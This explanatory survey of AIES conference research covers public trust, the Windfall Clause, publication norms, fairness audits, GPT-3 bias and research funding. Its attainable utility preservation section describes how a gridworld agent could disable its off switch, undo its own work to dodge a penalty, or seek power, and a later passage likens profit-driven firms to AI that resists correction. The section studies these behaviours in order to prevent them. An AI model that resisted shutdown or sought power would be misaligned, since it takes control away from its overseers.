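Trust was low to moderate. Half of respondents had at least "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had the same confidence in the US military. For managing AI, the figures were 41% for technology companies and 26% for the federal government. More than four in ten had no confidence in Facebook, which had recently been through the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, although a pilot survey in 2017 had already found unusual distrust of the company. Zhang and Dafoe found no link between support for AI and trust in the institutions behind it, whereas studies of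 genetically modified food had found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology support it more.

These opinions date from well before chatbots became common. By 2023, Dafoe and other researchers had reported that agreement on the need to manage AI carefully had grown in the US and Europe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites their survey results.

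### Attainable utility preservation

The robot in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" broke a vase because its reward function left vases out. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose a way to make such a robot careful without listing everything it should be careful about. Breaking a vase or spilling paint interferes with any goal that needs an intact vase or a clean floor. A robot that stays able to pursue a handful of goals, even random ones, will probably stay able to pursue the right one after its designers correct its reward function.

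The designer supplies the ordinary reward function $R$ and $n$ auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The term $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the robot could collect under $R_i$, counting later rewards for slightly less, if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then did its best at $R_i$. This is the "attainable utility" of that goal. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is

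$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The robot divides this by a scale, $C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which is its total attainable utility if it does nothing. It then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{P(s,a)}{C(s)}.$$

Dividing by the scale removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' units. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how cautious the robot is.

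Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing, so the scale is 16. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 but shoves a crate into a corner, which changes the two values to 4 and 8. The penalty is $6 + 2 = 8$, half the scale. A detour earns 0.9 and changes the values to 9.6 and 5.6, for a penalty of 0.8, a twentieth of the scale. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the paper, the shortcut scores $1 - 0.67 \times 0.5 = 0.665$ and the detour scores $0.9 - 0.67 \times 0.05 \approx 0.867$, so the robot takes the detour. It would do the same for any $\lambda$ above about 0.22.

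The shortcut made the second goal easier to achieve, and the penalty counted that gain as well. If it counted only losses, a robot could disable its off switch without being penalized. A robot can attain nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch just before a shutdown sharply raises its attainable utility for almost every goal.

A robot may also undo its own work if its penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which it never acted. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the robot keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same step.

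They tested the method on five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The table also includes relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach some states of its world.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP, compared with never acting | Full AUP |
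|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Bumping into a person | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Disabling its off switch | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the full version passed all five. But Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass with the same two design choices, so the table is better evidence for those choices than for attainable utility itself. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. This supports the idea that an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with its ability to achieve others.

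The off-switch result depends on an agent that plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its board. A simpler version without a model fails because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch one step later, which makes disabling it at once seem to change very little. In the paper's example, with the discount rate from the experiments, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250.

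Too much caution also makes the agent useless, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The goal is therefore worth only $1 - \lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes its task. The method has further problems outside gridworlds, because the penalty is the same for a large useful change as for a large harmful one, and doing nothing is not always safe, for example when driving a car on a motorway.

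Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later made the method work with a single random auxiliary goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Turner also studied a worrying implication of the same idea, that if keeping options open helps with most goals, then capable agents with most goals have a reason to gain power. He discussed this work, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents limited impact as something to try while there is no full solution to alignment.

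### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a legally binding promise, in advance, to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money might support people who lose their jobs to automation, and could go to other countries.

The amount a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

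| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit. The promise looks much cheaper beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of such profits and would then owe the same sum every year, and they discount the payments at about 10% a year. They get an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor, gave in 2015. (Redoing the sum at exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion. The 1% is a guess anyway, and the answer depends heavily on it.)

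The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend legally. American courts let managers give away company money if they can plausibly expect the company to benefit, and judge the decision by what was known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then and later brought him over $5.3 billion. The argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so a company that waits until it expects trillions may find the promise much harder to justify to shareholders.

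O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing these profits may be better overall, but a clause needs only one willing company, while tax reform needs a political majority, and most taxes stay in the country that collects them. Careful drafting can close loopholes that would let companies evade the clause, but they admit that the clause probably can't stop a company that decides to break its word.

*Democratising AI* (2023) still described the clause as a proposal. The closest existing arrangement was at OpenAI, and O'Keefe already had an OpenAI email address when the paper came out. OpenAI was a nonprofit until March 2019, when, as Zhang and Dafoe note, it announced a "capped-profit" company to attract investment. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI removed the cap and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares. The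 clause was supposed to prevent companies from renegotiating this kind of promise as large profits drew near.

### Whether to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and held back the largest version for fear that it would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics, also drawing on computer security, argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Partly for this reason, researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

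Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that computer security is a misleading comparison for AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks and distribute the fix by automatic update. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand. Misuse of AI is often more like the lock problem. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch.

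How much publication helps attackers depends on how capable they are. If 100 people wanted to run a disinformation campaign, and five could build the necessary model themselves while 80 couldn't use it even with the code, publication would make a difference only to the remaining 15. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Its boundaries depend on what researchers release, since trained models mostly help people who can't afford to train their own. The defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and might well have made the same discovery without the publication.

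Publishing a model can also help people detect its output. But when the Grover team filtered out the fakes its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, and to ignore the common argument that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. This is sensible if the field can agree on a rule, but a single laboratory that holds back while its rivals publish gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents very little.

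"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of risky cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. The paper leaves out the other benefits of openness, which could outweigh the harm. It also doesn't measure any of the quantities in its framework, so the framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to judge a particular release. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, three months before the conference.

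### Near-term and long-term

Most people at the conference would have recognised a split between "near-term" researchers, who work on problems such as biased software, and "long-term" ones, who worry about superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels run together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** is the research about today's AI or much more advanced AI?
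- **Impacts:** is it about effects now or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it give priority to the largest possible harms?

Each is a matter of degree. The labels also cause misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon. They disagreed more about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to help.

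Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is a good test of the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because it falls at different points on the four questions. It is about present capabilities, such as text generators and voice cloning. Some of the impacts are immediate, but a field's publishing habits can last for decades. The harms are fairly well understood and range from fraud against a company to state disinformation. "Near-term" describes the technology but leaves out much of the reason for writing the paper. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, is at the far end on all four questions, so "long-term" describes it well.

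The labels work for some papers and fail for others, and the failures matter most for research on the lasting effects of present-day AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the field has neglected this research, and they place their own work in it. A count that identifies long-term papers by the AI capabilities they discuss will miss some of it, because even a simple algorithm has long-term effects if it entrenches inequality for generations.

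### Fairness, audits and robot rights

Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises fairness research from within the field. Much of this work involves imagining a fair world, picking a statistic that would be equal between groups there, and adjusting software to close the actual gap. Political philosophers call this reasoning ideal theory. Fazelpour and Lipton object that it leaves out how the gap arose, who is responsible for it, and what the adjustment will do.

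Suppose an employer's software recommends 50% of applicants from one group and 30% from another. The gap looks the same whether the software learned from prejudiced managers or the second group had worse schools. If the software learned from prejudiced managers, the employer should correct it. If the schools were worse, equal recommendation rates might help, or might put people into jobs without the training they need, and much of the responsibility isn't the employer's. The gap shows that something needs explaining but not which remedy is right, which is a good argument against relying on fairness measures alone.

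"Saving Face", by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, applied similar scrutiny to audits of face recognition, a year after "Actionable Auditing" showed how well they could work. An auditor who wants to test software on darker-skinned women needs photographs of them, and collecting these can invade the privacy of the people the audit is meant to protect. A company may also fix only the task and the groups that the auditor measured. If the audit succeeds, the product may become better at surveillance. Raji and her colleagues still thought audits were essential, but did not want anyone to treat a good score as proof that a product should exist.

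Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk's poster, "Robot Rights? Let's Talk About Human Welfare Instead", came closest to directly attacking speculative work. They argue that robots are artifacts through which people act, and so are not the kind of thing that could have rights. They add that the debate over robot rights takes attention from people whom machines already harm through bias, lost privacy and the badly paid labour behind many AI systems.

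These arguments are independent. The first depends on the contested view that a mind requires a living body and a human kind of involvement in the world. Someone who thinks the right sort of information processing is enough for a mind will not accept it. The second could hold even if robots might one day deserve rights, because it is about where to direct attention now. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, it gives certainty more weight than extremity, and it adds a moral priority for the worst off. It is strongest against work that draws money or public concern away from present harms, but Birhane and van Dijk do not measure how much the robot rights debate does this.

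## The online edition of 2021 and the comparison with FAccT

The fourth AIES took place online from 19 to 21 May 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The first three editions had met in winter, alongside AAAI's main research conference. The conference accepted 106 of 278 submitted papers (38 percent), up from 71 accepted in New York, but only 27 were presented as talks. The program chairs were the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the law scholar Deirdre Mulligan, both of Berkeley, the philosopher Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, and Benjamin Kuipers of Michigan.

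No hour suits every time zone. The chairs asked the majority to accept a small inconvenience so that people in the worst-placed time zones could attend more easily, rather than picking the hours that suited most people. They called this somewhat Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought inequalities are just only if they help the worst off.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, also used Rawls in her keynote. Rawls asked which rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. According to AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2021), Ajunwa asked whether this approach could explain unintended bias in automated decisions and suggest a remedy.

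Timnit Gebru's biography on the same page begins "Until she recently got fired". She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Google dismissed her after what some employees called "unprecedented research censorship", according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. In her keynote she argued that academics publish more and more papers on fairness without addressing the structural causes of unfairness, and that this harms people from the communities they study.

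Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spoke about benchmark datasets, the shared collections of examples that researchers use to train and compare models. The datasets can violate people's privacy or leave some groups out. He argued that they play at least six roles in research and that the harm depends on the role, so researchers could reduce the harm and still keep what is scientifically useful.

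### Violence in GPT-3's completions

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. They gave it the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and let it continue. In 66 cases the continuation contained a word or phrase from a list of violent terms. When the prompt named other religious groups, the highest rate was about 15%, for Christians.

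They also had GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". It produced "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. For "Jewish", the comparable stereotype was "money", which it produced 5% of the time.

The list of violent terms is crude. It includes "shot" and "ax", and partial matches counted, so "two shots of vodka" and "relax" would both be classed as violent. But Abid and colleagues used the same list for every religion, so these errors can't explain much of a 50-point gap.

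A sentence of praise before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working", reduced the violence in GPT-3's completions. The rate of violent completions fell to an average of 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the best six. The peaceful adjectives weren't the most effective. "Calm" made little difference, whereas "luxurious" worked well because GPT-3 started writing about money and expensive meals. The praise changes the subject more than it removes the association between Muslims and violence, and Abid and colleagues doubted that it was a general solution.

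Later results are mixed. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained on human ratings. They found few violent completions and only a weak bias. But when they replaced the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names, and did the same for other religions, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims was clear. The retraining seems to have reduced bias mostly for prompts that named the religion. Even on those prompts, the later ChatGPT was many times more biased than InstructGPT, though less biased than GPT-3. Part of the difference from GPT-3 comes from a stricter definition of violence, since people read the flagged completions and removed false positives.

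The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo approved loan applicants slightly more often when the application described them as Muslim than when it described them as Jewish or Buddhist. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, designed a broader test, in which six newer models reason step by step or make decisions about asylum claims, loans and jobs. However, in the caption of their main results table they call the numbers "illustrative placeholders", so the paper offers a method but no usable findings yet. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

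### Who pays for AI ethics

A second poster was about the conference's own field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco-industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.

Tobacco companies set up a research council in 1954, and it eventually spent more than $130 million on independent research. Much of the science was good. But the council mostly funded work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and it favored projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The companies could point to the grants as proof of their social responsibility. Abdalla and Abdalla think technology money can similarly improve a company's image, give it influence over universities and their events, steer researchers' choice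 of questions, and help it find academics who will take its side. They do not claim that technology companies intend this. The tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when lawsuits forced the companies to release documents, and nobody has such documents for technology companies.

For evidence, the two brothers searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

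| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | No such funding | Unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

If past jobs, internships and graduate funding also count, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known funding had some financial tie to the companies.

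The 58% is uncertain because the true share at these universities could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on the 16 unknown cases. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn that elite universities are not typical. The share is the same for AI professors in general, so companies don't seem to single out ethics researchers. The funding may still be a concern, since ethics researchers are supposed to judge the companies. A larger limitation is that the count measures who takes the money but not how it affects their work. Finding that out would require comparing the questions and conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, as people did for tobacco.

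Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Others told the brothers that peer review was enough protection. They replied that medicine also had peer review when tobacco companies were funding it. This is a good answer, because reviewers can check whether a paper's conclusions follow but can't tell which papers were never written. The comparison with tobacco is easier to attack, since Abdalla and Abdalla admit that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes.

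They want all researchers to publish their funding, and they want AI ethics to be separate from computer science departments and financially independent of the companies. Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, told Williams that whoever gives up the money first is most likely to suffer for it. He suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities but was not optimistic. VentureBeat reports that the computer scientist Rediet Abebe had already said publicly that she would refuse Google's money. She said that one person might keep her work separate from her funding, but if many people take money from the same source, the whole field will drift towards work that suits that source.

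### Two long-term papers

The chairs had invited work on long-term issues. The AIES call for papers, *4th AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, gives "existential risks posed by the development of AI systems" and the philosophy of aligning AI with human values as examples of suitable subjects. The New York call had been much vaguer about such topics.

Judging by the titles on AIES's list, only two of the 106 papers clearly count as long-term work, Patrick Butlin's "AI Alignment and Human Reward" and Dominic Leggett's "Feeding the Beast: Superintelligence, Corporate Capitalism and the End of Humanity". A third, "Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence", arguably does. That is 2 to 3 percent, compared with 4 to 11 percent in New York. 41 titles are about fairness or bias, up from 19. Evidently, either the friendly sentence in the call attracted few long-term researchers or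 few of their papers were accepted.

Butlin considers human reward as a possible target for value alignment. In machine learning, reward is the signal that a system is trained to increase, and parts of the human brain seem to learn from something similar. But reward doesn't always match the other things people care about. A smoker may enjoy each cigarette and buy a packet every day, yet sincerely want to quit. A machine that promotes whatever her brain finds rewarding might bring her cigarettes, and so might one that copies her choices, but one that follows her considered wishes would not. The off-switch game leaves out this problem because it assumes that the human has a single utility function for the robot to learn.

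Leggett's title puts corporate capitalism next to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A company that pursues only profit has much in common with the robot that broke the vase, because it has no reason to protect anything that its accounts leave out. It may also resist correction, for instance by lobbying against a law that would restrain it. The comparison is weaker in other ways. A company can't do anything without the cooperation of its people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to journalists, but a very capable AI system might not need human cooperation.

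Both papers were posters. They made up such a small share of the programme that one or two more submissions would have changed that share a lot. The drop from the New York conference is therefore weak evidence of a trend by itself.

### FAT* becomes FAccT

Researchers could also send papers on fairness to FAT*, which grew out of workshops at machine-learning conferences and first met in February 2018, the same month as AIES. Shin (2020), who attended the first three meetings, says in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* that FAT* joined ACM in 2019 and became FAccT just after its Barcelona meeting in 2020. ACM was thus involved in both conferences.

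FAT* had a narrower subject than AIES and started out closer to computer science. It did not add separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities until 2020, when it also added sessions meant to include activists and others from outside universities. AIES had chairs from several disciplines from the beginning. But many people went to both conferences. "Gender Shades" appeared at FAT\*, and its sequel, "Actionable Auditing", appeared at AIES. Solon Barocas, Umang Bhatt, Michael Katell and Suresh Venkatasubramanian all had papers at FAT\* in 2020 and at AIES in 2021.

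Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) compared the two conferences' papers in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 papers from 2018 to 2021, nearly everything the two conferences had published. They called a paper "concrete" if it dealt with an existing technology or with particular groups of people, and "abstract" if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematical definitions. They called it "agnostic" if it never mentioned that a system might affect some people worse than others. Two people labelled most of the papers independently and nearly always agreed.

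| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES, papers (approximate) | 81 | 69 | 72 | 98 |
| FAccT, papers (approximate) | 16 | 41 | 69 | 81 |
| AIES, concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| FAccT, concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
| AIES, agnostic | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| FAccT, agnostic | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

(The numbers of papers are worked out from the percentages. The AIES figure for 2018 is higher than the 60 in the main programme, probably because it includes student papers.)

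FAccT began at about a fifth the size of AIES and had nearly caught up by 2020. AIES papers became much more likely to mention unequal effects, and by 2021 they were more often concrete than FAccT's. The chairs of the New York conference had asked for work on power and lived experience. The agnostic share did fall sharply that year, but unexpectedly, so did the concrete share. This fits the earlier impression that chairs have more control over speakers than over papers.

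Birhane and colleagues say openly that AI ethics should start from the experience of the people whom AI harms most, and their categories reflect this view. Carey's paper on shutdown would count as abstract and agnostic however good it was, so a conference that accepted less long-term work would automatically score better. But this can't explain most of the change at AIES, because the agnostic share fell by 36 percentage points and long-term papers never made up more than about 11 percent of the programme.

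### Who writes the papers

Acuna and Liang (2021), in *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, asked whether AI ethics conferences had more diverse authors than older computer science conferences. One might hope so, because the people harmed by biased software often belong to groups with few members in computer science. Acuna and Liang collected 381 papers from AIES and FAccT between 2018 and 2020, and 14,179 from ten large computer science conferences.

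| | AIES and FAccT together | Ten computer science conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Male authors | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| White authors | 52% | 37.2% |
| Black authors | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Authorships from the United States | 74% | 42% |
| Authors whose main field is computer science or AI | 70% | 88% |

The difference for Black authors is too small to distinguish from chance. The difference for white authors surprised Acuna and Liang, but much of it may be due to China, which supplied 19% of the authorships at the computer science conferences and only eight in total at AIES and FAccT. Excluding Chinese authorships would raise the white share at the computer science conferences to roughly 46% and close more than half of the gap. The ethics conferences were very American, and their share of white authors may not have been especially high by American standards.

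These figures have serious weaknesses. The study used a computer model to guess each author's race and gender from their name, which is unreliable for individuals and probably worse for some groups than others. It also pools AIES with FAccT, so it can't show which was more diverse. It does show that both were less interdisciplinary than their calls for papers suggest, since seven in ten authors came from computer science or AI. Google was the largest contributor, with 5% of authorships, which gives some support to the worry about company influence.

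Counting names also doesn't show how attendees experience the meetings. Emnet Tafesse of the research institute Data & Society spent a year studying the experiences of attendees of colour at three AI ethics conferences. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse found that these scholars had done much to set the field's agenda but were underrepresented at its conferences.

### Ethics and safety researchers

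AIES was supposed to bring together people who work on present harms and those who work on the control of future AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from AIES, FAccT and ten other conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. They labelled authors in the same way, using all of their papers, and looked at who had written with whom.

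Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp and conclude that the field is deeply divided. There probably is a divide, but this number exaggerates it. Suppose three people write two papers on shutdown problems together. All three get the label "safety" only because of those papers, yet every link between them then counts as one safety researcher choosing another. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it.

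They also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and took this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4%, so it mostly reflects how any network of co-authors works. Path lengths are more informative and show a real but modest gap, with 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs able to reach each other in five steps or fewer, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two separate communities. "Safety" here is also much broader than long-term work, since it includes making present-day systems robust.

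Roytburg and Miller, writing for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, praised the conference as an "inaugural act of unification" between AI safety and AI ethics. The first AIES call for papers had already covered both fields in 2017.

AIES has continued and grown. Roytburg and Miller count 583 AIES papers from 2020 onwards, about 400 of them later than the 2021 edition, and 890 at FAccT, which is now clearly the larger conference. In 2025 the sponsors of AIES included the US National Science Foundation, Google, Lenovo and IBM Research. Nobody appears to have counted the long-term papers in the recent editions, so it is unclear whether safety work has returned to AIES. Most safety work is certainly published elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers at the twelve conferences they studied, and AIES would account for only about a fifth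 of these even if all its papers were pure safety papers.
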